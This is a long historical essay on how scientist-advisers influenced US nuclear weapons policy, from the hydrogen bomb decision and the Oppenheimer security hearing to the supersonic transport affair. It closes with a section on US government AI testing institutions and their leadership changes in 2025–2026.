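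| Truman orders work on the Super, 1950 | Absent for opponents, partial for supporters | The Soviet test, Congress and the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Eisenhower offers to suspend testing, 1958 | Strong | Fallout protests and the Soviet halt that March |
| Kennedy orders coded locks, 1962 | Strong | The Joint Committee already wanted tighter custody |
| Three governments sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Partial | Fallout protests and the Cuban missile crisis |
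| The superpowers sign the ABM Treaty, 1972 | Partial | America's own missile defense program gave Moscow a reason to want limits |
| Reagan announces SDI, 1983 | Partial | Reagan already disliked relying on retaliation |
| Gorbachev stops tying a missile treaty to SDI, 1987 | Partial | He needed to cut military spending |

Some of these ratings are close calls. The 1946 rating could fairly be higher, because the May–Johnson bill had the president's support when the scientists began to fight it.

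### The 1963 test ban

Kennedy favored a test ban before he became president, so scientists did not need to convert him. As a senator he had opposed resuming American tests during the moratorium that began in 1958, and according to EBSCO he made a test ban a central issue of his 1960 campaign.

Eisenhower's position was less clear. He thought nuclear war unthinkable because there weren't "enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets", as the political scientist Emanuel Adler quotes him in *The emergence of cooperation* (1992). Yet he wavered on a test ban in June 1957, after Teller's group promised him clean bombs, and returned to it ten months later with PSAC's advice. The public was worried about fallout in both years. Sputnik and the Soviet halt to testing, which came in between, surely mattered, but it was PSAC that answered the AEC's technical objections.

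Besides technical advice, the main competing explanation for the treaty is public protest against fallout. Radioactive rain fell on Chicago in 1955, and in 1959 strontium-90, which the body stores in bone much as it stores calcium, turned up in wheat and milk. In *From Activism to Apathy* (1984), the historian Paul Boyer describes how Linus Pauling, the biologist Barry Commoner and other scientists warned of leukemia, bone cancer and genetic damage. The AEC denied that testing harmed anyone's health, although its internal studies raised questions about strontium-90 in food, according to the National Security Archive. In 2001 a government study tentatively concluded that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

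So the protests were partly the work of scientists too. But Pauling and Commoner were outsiders, so what they achieved is evidence for the value of going public rather than of access.

The treaty's timing is another reason not to give the insiders too much credit. Moscow rejected a ban limited to the atmosphere when Eisenhower proposed it in April 1959, and turned down similar offers from Kennedy and Macmillan in 1961 and 1962. The technical argument for such a ban hardly changed in those years. But by 1963 the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev, and History.com's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* calls it a major impetus for reviving the talks. Khrushchev's quarrel with China also gave him more reason to improve relations with the West.

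Insiders still helped at home. *Scientific Federal Agencies & the United States Negotiation*, an article in a student journal, credits PSAC with keeping the president informed and easing domestic worries about the treaty. This was useful in the Senate, where Teller testified against the treaty.

The treaty also did little to restrict the weapons laboratories, because they could keep testing underground. An essay in The New York Review of Books criticized the result as "a bonanza for the military", because the laboratories learned to do underground almost everything that scientists had once thought possible only in the atmosphere. A ban on underground tests would have met much stronger resistance. Technical advice therefore made the treaty workable and shaped its terms, but politics probably decided its timing and how little it restricted the laboratories.

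### The 1950 decision on the hydrogen bomb

Truman seems to have leaned towards the Super before he formally decided. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had argued that the United States would be in an intolerable position if only the Soviets had the weapon. On 19 January 1950, twelve days before his announcement, Truman told an aide that another paper from the Chiefs made a lot of sense.

The GAC gave Truman a technical estimate along with its moral and political objections. The estimate made the weapon sound achievable enough to help its supporters. If the usual account of the final meeting is right, Truman cared mainly about whether the Russians could build one. Neither group of physicists denied that the Russians could. They disagreed about how Stalin would respond to American restraint and how much danger the country could accept, and Truman had no reason to prefer Oppenheimer's opinion on those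 questions to a general's or a senator's.

It is less clear what would have happened without Teller, Lawrence and Strauss, but Truman would probably have given the same order some months later. The Soviet test had alarmed Congress, McMahon wanted the strongest possible response, and the military was unlikely to turn down a bomb of that size once it knew about it. Somebody still had to say that the Super was worth trying, and Strauss and the Berkeley physicists did so within weeks of the test. The GAC's report led to a fuller review than the Super's supporters wanted, but it's hard to find anything it changed in the final decision.

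### Why advice succeeded or failed

The political scientist Robert Gilpin wrote an early account of these quarrels, published in 1962. An essay named after his book, the Federation of American Scientists' *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy*, summarizes the three schools into which he sorted the scientists:

- The control school put international agreement first. Gilpin traced it to the Franck Report.
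- The finite containment school accepted atomic bombs as a way to hold back the Soviet Union, but resisted ever more powerful weapons. Most of the GAC belonged here in 1949. Oppenheimer had still been praising international control two years earlier, while doubting that the Soviets would agree to it.
- The infinite containment school, which included Teller and Lawrence, thought the arms race would continue until the political conflict behind it ended. Many of its members also wanted to declassify nuclear secrets, provided that nations had first united against military use or that peaceful countries had enough weapons to defeat an aggressor.

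If Gilpin was right, an official who hears conflicting technical advice is often also hearing a political argument, and can pick the expert whose politics he prefers. The moral of Gilpin's book, according to the review *Mixing Science with Politics*, is that technical analysis cannot in practice be separated from political choice. According to the review, Gilpin enjoyed describing how the Soviet diplomat Semyon Tsarapkin outmaneuvered the politically naive American scientists. Gilpin's remedy was to make scientists with opposing politics argue with each other, and to have insiders and outsiders work together on studies lasting several months.

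Gilpin's categories are rather crude. Davidon objected in *Blind to Reality* that Gilpin put Szilard, Pauling, Rabinowitch and the whole of Pugwash into a single control school. Pugwash had in fact eased Szilard and Pauling out. Grouping them all together makes their influence harder to explain, because they used very different methods.

Adler focuses more on how scientists who disagreed could still change policy together. He calls them an epistemic community, meaning a network of recognized experts who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of evidence and a policy goal. The American arms control community combined physicists, many of whom had worked in wartime laboratories, with strategists such as the economist Thomas Schelling. Its several factions agreed on enough to oppose the strategists who thought a country could fight and win a nuclear war. Jerome Wiesner joined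 after working on a 1957 study of American defenses, which convinced him that no defense could prevent enormous loss of life while the Soviets kept matching American efforts.

The community's main idea was that two enemies could both gain by making a surprise attack less tempting, even if they had little trust in each other. In Adler's account, American experts developed the idea, the US government chose it as a basis for negotiation, and it spread to Soviet experts and officials. The ABM Treaty then put the idea into practice. He compares this to evolution because governments select a few ideas from many and institutions preserve them.

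Adler offers this as an alternative to structural realism, the theory that states act mainly according to the distribution of power among them. His account explains the terms of the ABM Treaty better than its timing. Cost and the military balance gave both countries reasons to want a deal by 1972, but they don't explain why the two countries limited defenses so much more tightly than offensive missiles, as the experts had been urging.

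In Adler's account, an individual expert can matter without seeing the president. He ranks Szilard among the most influential thinkers behind arms control, although Szilard stayed outside government. Szilard was one of the first to oppose missile defense, and he foresaw the nuclear stalemate about a decade before arms control ideas became prominent.

Evangelista's explanation is that scientists have difficulty reaching a centralized state, but the state can act quickly once they reach it. This fits some American decisions too. Kennedy could order locks on nuclear weapons, and Eisenhower could offer to suspend nuclear tests, each on his own authority, whereas a treaty needed approval from two-thirds of the Senate. In his 1995 article *The paradox of state strength*, Evangelista described the paradox that disarmament campaigners lost influence over Moscow after 1989 as they gained freedom.

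Centralization can't be the whole explanation, because Khrushchev had great power and usually ignored his physicists. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) emphasize the Soviet Union's economic decline, which made competing with the West harder to afford. The decline may well explain why Gorbachev wanted cuts, but it explains much less well why he let American seismologists set up instruments around his main test site, an idea that came from scientists.

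### Does an adviser need to hold power?

Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis are more pessimistic. They argue that only decision-makers can reliably affect decisions, because officials can ignore even an adviser who has prestige, expertise, access and good arguments. They cite four goals that Szilard and Bohr failed to achieve: giving scientists more say in running the Manhattan Project, sparing Japan from the bomb, convincing Truman that the Soviets would soon have one, and establishing international control of nuclear weapons.

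Bohr's failure is especially striking because he had reached both Roosevelt and Churchill. But all four failures come from a few years around the end of the Second World War, when the same small group of people was trying to do some of the hardest things in politics. Killian in 1958 and Agnew in the early 1960s had much better results without holding power. The biologist Matthew Meselson argued for giving up biological weapons, and Nixon renounced them in 1969, though the military had not valued them highly.

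Even Szilard may have had more influence than Burja and Lerangis suggest. He spent a day in March 1944 talking to Vannevar Bush about international control, and The Nuclear World's *Scientists and Politicians* says this helped prompt Bush and Conant's proposals to the government that year. Other historians trace those proposals to worries about Roosevelt's ideas, so Szilard's part is uncertain.

Holding power doesn't guarantee results either. Kennedy and Macmillan both wanted a ban on all nuclear tests but had to settle for a partial one. Expecting access to change decisions "reliably" therefore holds advisers to a standard that presidents and prime ministers also fail to meet.

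A weaker version of the thesis is that advisers need to understand well the institutions they hope to influence. This fits much of the record. Szilard sent his petition through the Army, which had good reason to delay it, while Agnew worked with a congressional committee that already wanted what he was offering. But hindsight makes it easy to blame any failure on misreading the institution, and Szilard could not have foreseen Roosevelt's death however well he understood Washington.

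### What the successes had in common

In each of the three strong cases, someone could get the scientists' advice to the president. Bush did this in 1941 and Killian in 1958. In 1962, both the Joint Committee and Wiesner supported the locks.

The decisions also depended on technical facts that officials couldn't establish themselves. Roosevelt needed to know whether a bomb could be small enough to carry and ready in time for the war. Eisenhower needed to know whether instruments could detect secret tests, and Kennedy needed to know whether a switch could make a stolen bomb useless. Events had made all three presidents willing to listen: the war in 1941, Sputnik in 1957, and in Kennedy's case the discovery of how poorly American soldiers were guarding bombs in Europe.

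A light burden on the institutions involved helped in some cases but not all. Locks were cheap, and the 1963 treaty let the laboratories keep testing. But the Manhattan Project was enormously expensive, and the moratorium that followed Eisenhower's offer stopped the laboratories' tests altogether. A determined president can impose such burdens. When nobody at the top is pushing, the burden matters far more, as Peurifoy found during the sixteen years it took to get the SRAM-A off alert.

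None of this ensures that influential advice is good. Teller also had patrons and a technical claim that officials couldn't check, and he swayed Eisenhower in 1957 and Reagan's advisers in the 1980s. Ten famous decisions are a small sample, and anyone who looks for common features after learning the results will find some.

### Selective memory

Ord lists individuals who seem to have changed the course of the bomb's development, from Szilard to Truman, but warns that the list favors people whose actions were easy to observe. It also favors those who turned out to have large effects. A scientist deciding whether to become an adviser would need to know how much influence a dedicated person could expect. The many who tried and had no influence, few of whom wrote memoirs, matter just as much to that estimate.

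Those who did write had reputations to protect, and the public tends to remember one episode from each life. People remember Szilard for opposing the use of the bomb in 1945, but in January 1944 he wrote to Bush that strict international control would hardly be politically possible "unless high efficiency atomic bombs have actually been used in this war".

Decision-makers often left even less evidence of their reasons. Roosevelt rarely explained himself. When Bush asked whether the secretary of the navy should join the discussions about the bomb, the president gave a strange smile and said, "No, I guess not, not now."

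Secrecy and silence can also hide successes. If the 1967 study of nuclear weapons in Vietnam persuaded an officer not to propose using them, he would have had no reason to write that down.

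## What access cost: the Oppenheimer hearing and the price of a clearance

Advisers gave something up for access whether or not that access changed a decision, and Oppenheimer lost his access more publicly than any other adviser. He left the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee in 1952, but he kept a consultant's contract with the commission and the clearance that went with it.

### Borden's letter and the charges

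On 7 November 1953 William Borden wrote to J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI director, that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. Borden had run the Joint Committee's staff under McMahon and had wanted the hydrogen bomb as much as McMahon did. He had no new evidence of spying and built his case on Oppenheimer's prewar Communist friends and postwar advice, which Borden thought had suited Moscow too well to be innocent.

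Eisenhower saw little new in the letter, but Senator Joseph McCarthy was hunting for Communists in government and might have taken up the case. On 3 December the president ordered a "blank wall" between Oppenheimer and secret information. That April he had tightened the test for government employment, so that hiring or keeping someone had to be "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security". On 21 December Strauss, the AEC's chairman since that summer, gave Oppenheimer a choice between resigning and answering charges. Oppenheimer replied that resigning would mean agreeing that he was unfit to serve.

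Most of the charges against Oppenheimer concerned old associations. Time described him as a "fellow traveler" who was active in Communist front groups from late 1936 until about 1942. His wife, his brother and a former fiancée had all belonged to the Communist Party.

The Chevalier incident was more serious. Early in 1943 Haakon Chevalier, a friend who taught French literature at Berkeley, told Oppenheimer that an engineer named George Eltenton could pass technical information to the Soviet consulate. Oppenheimer refused at once but waited until August to warn Army security officers about Eltenton. He then protected Chevalier with a story about an unnamed go-between who had approached three people on the project. He named Chevalier only in December, when Groves ordered him to. Oppenheimer stayed friends with Chevalier and visited him in Paris in December 1953.

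The last charge was about Oppenheimer's advice. The AEC's general manager, Kenneth Nichols, accused him of opposing the hydrogen bomb in 1949, continuing to oppose it after Truman ordered its development, and discouraging other scientists from working on it.

The AEC could have avoided a hearing by letting Oppenheimer's contract run out on 30 June 1954. I. I. Rabi testified that "if you don't want to consult the guy, you don't consult him, period". *Time* quotes the official answer that Los Alamos was still sending Oppenheimer its most sensitive reports, and scientists there needed to know whether they could go on asking him about them.

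### The hearing

The hearing ran from 12 April to 6 May 1954. Gordon Gray, a university president and former secretary of the Army, chaired the three-man board. The other members were Thomas Morgan, a retired industrialist, and Ward Evans, a chemistry professor. The AEC's lawyer, Roger Robb, questioned witnesses as a prosecutor would, although the hearing was officially an inquiry and not a trial.

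The board's members first spent a week with Robb reading FBI files that Oppenheimer's lawyers never saw. Oppenheimer's lead counsel, Lloyd Garrison, had at first decided not to seek a clearance. When he changed his mind, the AEC did not grant one in time, so he had to leave the room whenever secret matters came up. The FBI was also tapping Oppenheimer's telephone in Princeton. Hoover sent Strauss reports on Oppenheimer's talks with his lawyers, so Strauss, who would later vote on the case, could follow the defense as it prepared.

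The Atomic Energy Commission (1954) maintained that Oppenheimer had "a just hearing", with four lawyers and the chance to cross-examine every witness. He did have those rights, but they helped him much less against an opponent who had read the evidence first. Robb had the transcript of a 1943 interview that Army officers had secretly recorded, and he made Oppenheimer explain it on the spot. Oppenheimer told him he had made up the story about three approaches "because I was an idiot."

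Many eminent people testified for Oppenheimer. Groves, who had chosen him to run Los Alamos, said he would appoint him again under the same conditions, according to Time. But Groves also said he would not clear him under the law as it stood in 1954.

Teller testified on 28 April that he had always assumed Oppenheimer was loyal, but wanted the country's vital interests "in hands which I understand better, and therefore trust more". He added that if the question was Oppenheimer's wisdom and judgment since 1945, it would be wiser not to grant clearance. He was telling a security board that Oppenheimer had given bad advice. Many physicists never forgave him, and that summer an old colleague at Los Alamos refused to shake his hand.

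On 27 May the board voted 2–1 against Oppenheimer. Gray and Morgan found him loyal and unusually discreet with secrets, but gave four reasons for refusing clearance:

- He had shown a serious disregard for the requirements of the security system.
- He was open to influence in ways that could endanger security.
- His conduct over the hydrogen bomb was disturbing enough to raise doubts about his future role.
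- He had been less than candid in parts of his testimony.

Evans dissented, writing that the AEC had known nearly all of this when it cleared Oppenheimer in 1947 and that Oppenheimer had since become less of a risk.

Nichols (1954) told Oppenheimer the next day that he could ask a second board to review the case. His lawyers asked to argue before the five AEC commissioners instead. The commissioners refused to hear them but gave them until 7 June to file a written brief, and one commissioner, Joseph Campbell, thought even allowing a brief departed from the procedures (Atomic Energy Commission). On 15 June the AEC published the 992-page transcript. FAS pointed out at the time that the board had assured each witness that the AEC would "initiate no releases about these proceedings".

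The commissioners voted 4–1 against Oppenheimer on 29 June, the day before his contract ended.

### Security concerns and punished advice

Some of the case against Oppenheimer was about security. He had held back a report of attempted espionage for months and then lied to the officers investigating it. An ordinary employee who did this might well have lost his clearance, and a board could reasonably ask why the director of Los Alamos should be treated better. The commission's majority relied mainly on this kind of evidence, citing "fundamental defects" in his character and listing six occasions on which they thought he had misled officials or given unreliable testimony.

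But Groves had known about Chevalier since 1943, and the FBI had heard Oppenheimer admit in 1946 that part of his story was false. Apart from the visit to Paris, the main thing he had done since the AEC cleared him in 1947 was give advice that Strauss, Teller and the Air Force disliked. The security evidence can explain why someone might have refused him a clearance in 1943, but not why the government took it away ten years later.

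Gray and Morgan said they were not punishing Oppenheimer for an opinion. They accepted that he could oppose the hydrogen bomb before Truman decided to pursue it, but thought the project would have moved faster if he had supported it enthusiastically afterwards. This was the most dangerous of their four reasons for recommending against his clearance. Advisers can't produce enthusiasm on request, and if a clearance depends on it, they will learn to hide their doubts. To their credit, Nichols and the commission's majority dropped this reason. But that majority included Strauss, who had led the campaign for the hydrogen bomb and was now judging its best-known opponent.

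One of the commission's six examples fell somewhere between the two. Oppenheimer had testified that Glenn Seaborg, the member who missed the GAC's 1949 meeting, had not given his views on the Super. But Seaborg had written to him beforehand to say, reluctantly, that he could not conclude that the country should not build it. Failing to report a colleague's dissent is wrong, but it is weak evidence that an adviser will leak secrets, and the remedy is to correct the record of the advice.

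Henry Smyth was the only scientist among the commissioners and the only one to vote for Oppenheimer. In *Decision and Opinions of the United States Atomic Energy Commission* (Smyth, 1954), he treated the decision narrowly, as a prediction about whether Oppenheimer would endanger secrets. The government had watched Oppenheimer for most of the past eleven years, and Smyth saw no sign that he had ever revealed a secret. At the other extreme, Commissioner Thomas Murray called Oppenheimer disloyal because he had not obeyed the security rules, a definition that would make almost any serious lapse disloyal.

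The government took 68 years to vacate the 1954 decision against Oppenheimer, who died in 1967. In 2004 a Senate committee unanimously praised his loyal service, but its resolution left out the hearing, according to *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, an online account of the case. Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision on 16 December 2022. She found that the AEC had violated its own regulations, and that its leaders seemed to have wanted to discredit Oppenheimer in debates over nuclear policy more than to protect secrets. She did not rule on whether he should have had a clearance.

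### Whether the case silenced other scientists

Several hundred scientists at Los Alamos signed protests, at some risk, since they needed clearances themselves. The case was public partly because Oppenheimer, according to Time's *A Matter of Character*, was the first to release the charges, along with a long account of his life.

Leading physicists continued to advise the government after the hearing. Within four years, Rabi and Hans Bethe, who had both testified for Oppenheimer, were advising Eisenhower on nuclear testing. Strauss opposed their advice, but both kept their clearances. PSAC's work on the test ban also suggests that the case did not frighten everyone who disagreed with the AEC.

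But famous men with secure posts were the least likely to be frightened. That October the Navy suspended Edward Condon's clearance, three months after he had regained it, and he soon gave up his job running research at Corning Glass Works. A younger physicist could conclude that losing a clearance might end his job too. People who decide not to write a memorandum leave no evidence of it, so a count of protests will always understate the damage done by a case like this. Advisers may also have learned from the hearing to keep to technical arguments. Freeman Dyson and his colleagues left morality out of their 1967 study of nuclear weapons in Vietnam, though they had a good tactical reason to do so.

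It is also hard to show that the case drove scientists to organize. The Russell–Einstein Manifesto and the campaigns against fallout soon followed, but the Bravo test, six weeks before the hearing opened, is a more likely cause.

The hearing gave officials a lasting argument for secrecy. Twenty years later the physicists Primack and von Hippel (1974), in *Toward an Open Advisory System*, described a widespread belief among scientists that Oppenheimer had suffered because he was too visible. People who wanted to keep advice confidential could therefore say they were protecting the adviser. Primack and von Hippel sympathized but thought too much protection invited abuse, because officials can safely misquote an adviser who is out of public view.

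### Staying quiet in order to be heard

Most advisers never faced a hearing. They were more likely to give up their independence gradually, while remaining on good terms with everyone.

The best description comes from James Thomson, an East Asia specialist rather than a scientist, who worked at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968), Thomson asked what had become of the people in government who doubted the war. Many stayed, and their colleagues made them feel welcome. George Ball, the under secretary of state, became the official devil's advocate, and the others asked him to speak before each escalation. He felt he had fought for what was right, they felt they had heard the other side, and the escalation went ahead. President Johnson is said to have greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson enjoyed being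 his own boss's "favorite dove".

Thomson called the main reason for staying in government the "effectiveness" trap. An official gives way on one question so that people will listen to him on the next, then gives way on that one too. The government also used the doubters to calm its critics. Thomson met with delegations of protesters so that they would not bother busier men. He also had to write a White House pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and tried unsuccessfully to have a question mark added to the title.

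Thomson allowed that things might have got worse faster without Ball. This uncertainty makes the trap hard to recognize from inside, because each compromise can be sensible and the adviser can never know what his silence achieved. A rough test is whether he can name a decision on which he finally used the influence he was saving.

### What secret knowledge does to judgment

Late in 1968, when Henry Kissinger was about to become Nixon's national security adviser, Daniel Ellsberg warned him about the dozen or more special clearances he would soon receive. Ellsberg was a RAND analyst who later leaked the Pentagon Papers. Mother Jones' *Daniel Ellsberg on the Limits of Knowledge* (2010) reprints the warning from his memoir.

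Ellsberg predicted that Kissinger would first be thrilled by the new information, then feel like a fool for having written about these subjects without it. After about two weeks he would forget that he had ever lacked it and think everyone else was a fool. He would need two or three years to learn that secret information is often wrong. By then he would have stopped listening to people without clearances, because he would always be wondering what they would say if they knew what he knew. He would also have to lie to them, so he would think about what he wanted them to believe instead of what they could teach him. Ellsberg said that Kissinger might eventually become "something like a moron".

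This is one man's recollection, published more than thirty years later. *Who Will Tell the People?*, The Nation's review of the memoir, cautions that Ellsberg's view of his dealings with other people is open to question. But the process he described is plausible, and there is an example from the early nuclear years. Groves had secret surveys of the world's uranium, yet he expected the first Soviet bomb much later than Franck's committee did. The committee reasoned mainly from widely known physics.

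Part-time advisers are probably less vulnerable, because they go back to colleagues who have no clearances and don't mind telling them they are wrong. They can also choose to listen to outsiders. In 1962 Richard Garwin, then in his first term on PSAC, brought the committee Rachel Carson's articles on the dangers of pesticides, which government and industry scientists had mostly dismissed. A PSAC panel questioned Carson for most of a day and found her more moderate than it expected. In May 1963 it recommended phasing out long-lasting poisons such as DDT. Primack and von Hippel (1974), in *The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors*, count this as the advisory system at its best but point out that Carson had raised the problem and the insiders had only responded. The subject also wasn't secret, which made it much easier for an outsider to take part.

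### The supersonic transport affair

Officials sometimes want advice for political protection rather than for its content. Myron Tribus, a former assistant secretary of commerce, said he had used the National Academy of Sciences to "protect myself against other bureaucrats and politicians". Groves had said much the same of the Interim Committee in 1945. Advisers used this way lend their names to decisions that officials have already made. One leader of JASON's 1966 Vietnam study told Primack and von Hippel (*The Advisor's Dilemma*, 1974) that he had been "a dupe", and he resigned from all his advisory posts.

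The dispute over an American supersonic airliner shows how this works and what an adviser can do about it. It involved the same White House committee and several of the same physicists, though it had nothing to do with nuclear weapons.

President Kennedy committed the government to the supersonic transport (SST) in 1963, mainly to keep up with the British–French Concorde. An aircraft flying faster than sound drags a shock wave behind it, as a boat makes a bow wave, and people on the ground hear it as a boom. The boom hits a strip tens of miles wide along the whole supersonic part of the route. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) subjected Oklahoma City to eight booms a day for five months. More than 15,000 people complained, and 27 percent of residents polled did not think they could learn to live with the noise.

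Those booms were weaker than the ones the SST would make. Boeing's design grew to more than twice its original target weight. According to Primack and von Hippel's *The Supersonic Transport* (1974), the expected boom pressure rose from under 1.5 to 2 pounds per square foot in level flight, and from under 2 to 3.5 during acceleration.

Nixon ordered two reviews when he took office in 1969. A committee of senior officials reported serious doubts about the plane's economics and said a very high percentage of people would find the booms intolerable. A panel of outside experts under Garwin went further and recommended that the government cancel the contracts. In September Nixon decided to go ahead with the plane. His administration kept Garwin's report secret and released the officials' papers only after a congressman, Henry Reuss, pressed hard for them.

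William Magruder, who ran the program, then told Congress that there was no evidence the SST would do significant environmental harm. He called this "the considered opinion of the scientific authorities" who had advised the government. Members of Congress could not check this against Garwin's report. Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, had written in March 1969 that the government should not subsidize the plane. A year later he said he shared the president's faith that industry would solve the problems. He told another congressman, "I am a soldier." DuBridge was not a timid man. He had been president of Caltech and had testified for Oppenheimer in 1954.

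Garwin was still a member of PSAC when he agreed to testify before congressional committees, which had invited him after DuBridge mentioned his report in public. He described how the FAA had relaxed its requirements each time Boeing failed to meet them. His best-known line was that one SST taking off would make as much noise as fifty jumbo jets. The SST would reach 125 decibels and the limit for jumbo jets was 108, a difference of 17 decibels, which means about 50 times the sound power. The comparison was correct, but it made the plane sound worse than it would to a listener. By the usual rule that loudness doubles with every ten decibels, the SST would have seemed only about three times as loud as one jumbo jet.

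He then wrote to newspapers, appeared on television and visited the program's supporters in Congress. In 1970 the House approved money for the SST by 176 to 172, and in December the Senate voted it down, 52 to 41. Congress ended the program in March 1971.

Garwin's part was useful but probably not decisive. Suisman, in *The Great Boomdoggle*, credits the booms and the citizens who organized against them. In 1967 William Shurcliff, a physicist who had been Vannevar Bush's liaison with the Manhattan Project, founded a league against the sonic boom. He ran it in his evenings, and it grew to some 4,000 members. He used only public information, and Primack and von Hippel think he was perhaps the most effective of the scientists who fought the plane. Garwin's experience inside government helped him get attention, and it meant that Magruder could not claim the support of every expert who had advised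 the president.

Garwin didn't release the report, so Nixon's defense of keeping it secret doesn't show that Garwin broke the rules. Nixon said that reports for the president "are supposed to be held in confidence", and that some of their writers had been promised this. Two citizens had to sue for the report, as Chief Judge Bazelon (1971) explains in *Gary A. Soucie et al., Appellants*. A lower court had ruled that the White House science office was exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, the law on public access to government records. The appeals court reversed that ruling on 13 April 1971, weeks after Congress had cancelled the plane. The government then released the report, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Garwin Report Release Moots Soucie v. David* (1971).

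The better complaint is that Garwin campaigned against the president's policy while serving on the president's own committee. The affair contributed to PSAC's abolition, so his decision hurt other advisers too. But he took the dispute to Congress only after Nixon had rejected his advice and officials were misrepresenting what experts thought. If he had stayed quiet, his reputation would have kept supporting a claim he knew was wrong. Resigning first would have answered the complaint about loyalty, but it would also have removed one of the few PSAC members willing to take such a dispute to Congress.

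### Codes for advisers

In 1971 the Operations Research Society of America published guidelines that strongly favored the client, together with an attack on the scientists who had testified against missile defense. The guidelines said an analyst should obey "any ground rules about confidentiality" the client set, and report only to the people who had paid for the study unless those people authorized wider disclosure.

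Primack and von Hippel proposed something close to the opposite:

1. Advisers have an obligation to bring to public attention government policies or practices that threaten public health and welfare.
2. They have a responsibility to speak out when they believe that officials are damaging public debate by misrepresenting or suppressing information.

They rejected the comparison with a lawyer's duty to a client because it treats Congress and the public as the other side in a lawsuit. They also rejected the argument that an adviser's duty ends with informing an elected president, because citizens have to judge the president's policies too. In support, they could cite a code Congress had adopted in 1958, under which officials should put loyalty to country above loyalty to "persons, party, or Government department".

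Their best argument is that an adviser deciding whether to speak out keeps putting it off. He weighs what he could achieve now against what he might achieve later by keeping his access, and he knows how hard the present fight is but imagines future ones as easier. Ball and Thomson would have recognized this reasoning. Primack and von Hippel suggested that advisers who were unsure whether a danger was real ask who should decide whether to run the risk. If the answer was the public, people needed to hear about the danger before the evidence was complete.

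*Advice and Dissent* (Primack and von Hippel, 1974), the book that contains these chapters, also makes the stronger claim that public activity influenced the outcome more than confidential advice did in every controversy Primack and von Hippel studied. But they had chosen issues that became national debates. Confidential advice works best when it settles a matter before there is a debate, as PSAC did for Eisenhower in 1958, so their method would miss many of its successes. Their evidence shows that going public can work, but not that it usually works better than confidential advice.

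Neither code covers much of what officials owe in return. Congress dealt with part of this in the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which requires committees to announce their meetings and open their papers to the public, with exceptions that include secret material. The National Academies later published an essay suggesting principles for part-time advisers and the officials they serve.

Advice on nuclear weapons is the hardest case for any such code. Garwin could discuss the SST's noise freely because nobody had classified it. An adviser whose proof is Restricted Data needs permission from the government they advise to publish anything close to it. Bethe and Garwin got that permission in 1967 for the talk that became their article against missile defense. Bethe recalled spending ten days on the telephone urging Pentagon officials to clear it. John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research,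 finally gave up a Saturday of golf to read it himself.

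## AI researchers inside defense and intelligence work in 2025 and 2026

Hans Bethe needed the Pentagon's permission to publish on missile defense because the subject involved official secrets. US law has no category like Restricted Data for AI, and private companies hold most of what officials want to know about the latest models. AI researchers who want access to US officials therefore mostly join the government's testing center or work for a company that supplies defense and intelligence agencies. In 2026 the Trump administration chose a new head of the center and dropped him within days, and barred one of the leading companies from defense work.

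### From AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards. The institute could not stop a company from releasing a model. Leading companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it and to follow the administration's testing guidelines, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

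Paul Christiano became the institute's head of AI safety in April 2024. At OpenAI he had helped develop the method of training language models on people's ratings of their answers, and he had long been well known for warning that AI might escape human control. His job at the institute was to design and run tests of AI models for abilities that could threaten national security. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their models before release.

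The institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced in early February 2025, soon after Trump took office, that she was leaving. Fortune (2025) quotes her as saying that no other group in the government could match the institute's technical skill. In June the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, Stanciuc (2026) calls the renaming more than cosmetic because it moved the emphasis from safety to standards and innovation.

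Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* reports that Trump ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". By October 2026 CAISI had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its budget is $10 million a year.

### Burns and Fall

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the center. *The Washington Post* reported that he started on a Monday and that the White House pushed him out that Thursday. The story, quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), cited anonymous sources who said officials were concerned that Burns had worked for Anthropic, which was fighting with the administration. According to MeriTalk's summary of the story,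 the White House acted after it realized where he had worked.

The Commerce Department gave a different account, reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). It said Burns was still going through the hiring process when the department picked someone else. An official thanked him for his willingness to serve.

In both versions, the government chose Burns and then changed its mind. If the *Post* is right about the reason, officials had reason to worry, because the director would have been judging models made by his former employer and its rivals. But his work at Anthropic was no secret, and they could have raised it before they hired him. A rule against hiring from the AI companies would also exclude many of the people who know best how to test these models.

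The replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. The Commerce Department confirmed his resignation on 20 July, about three months after he took over, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The department told The Daily Signal that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, would also serve as acting head of the center. The center still had no permanent director in November.

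### The end of published evaluations

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. Under the order, developers can voluntarily give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other partners. The order assigned national security agencies to design the framework for reviewing these models, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the reviews may build on CAISI's existing evaluations.

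A week later *The Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much the public should see.

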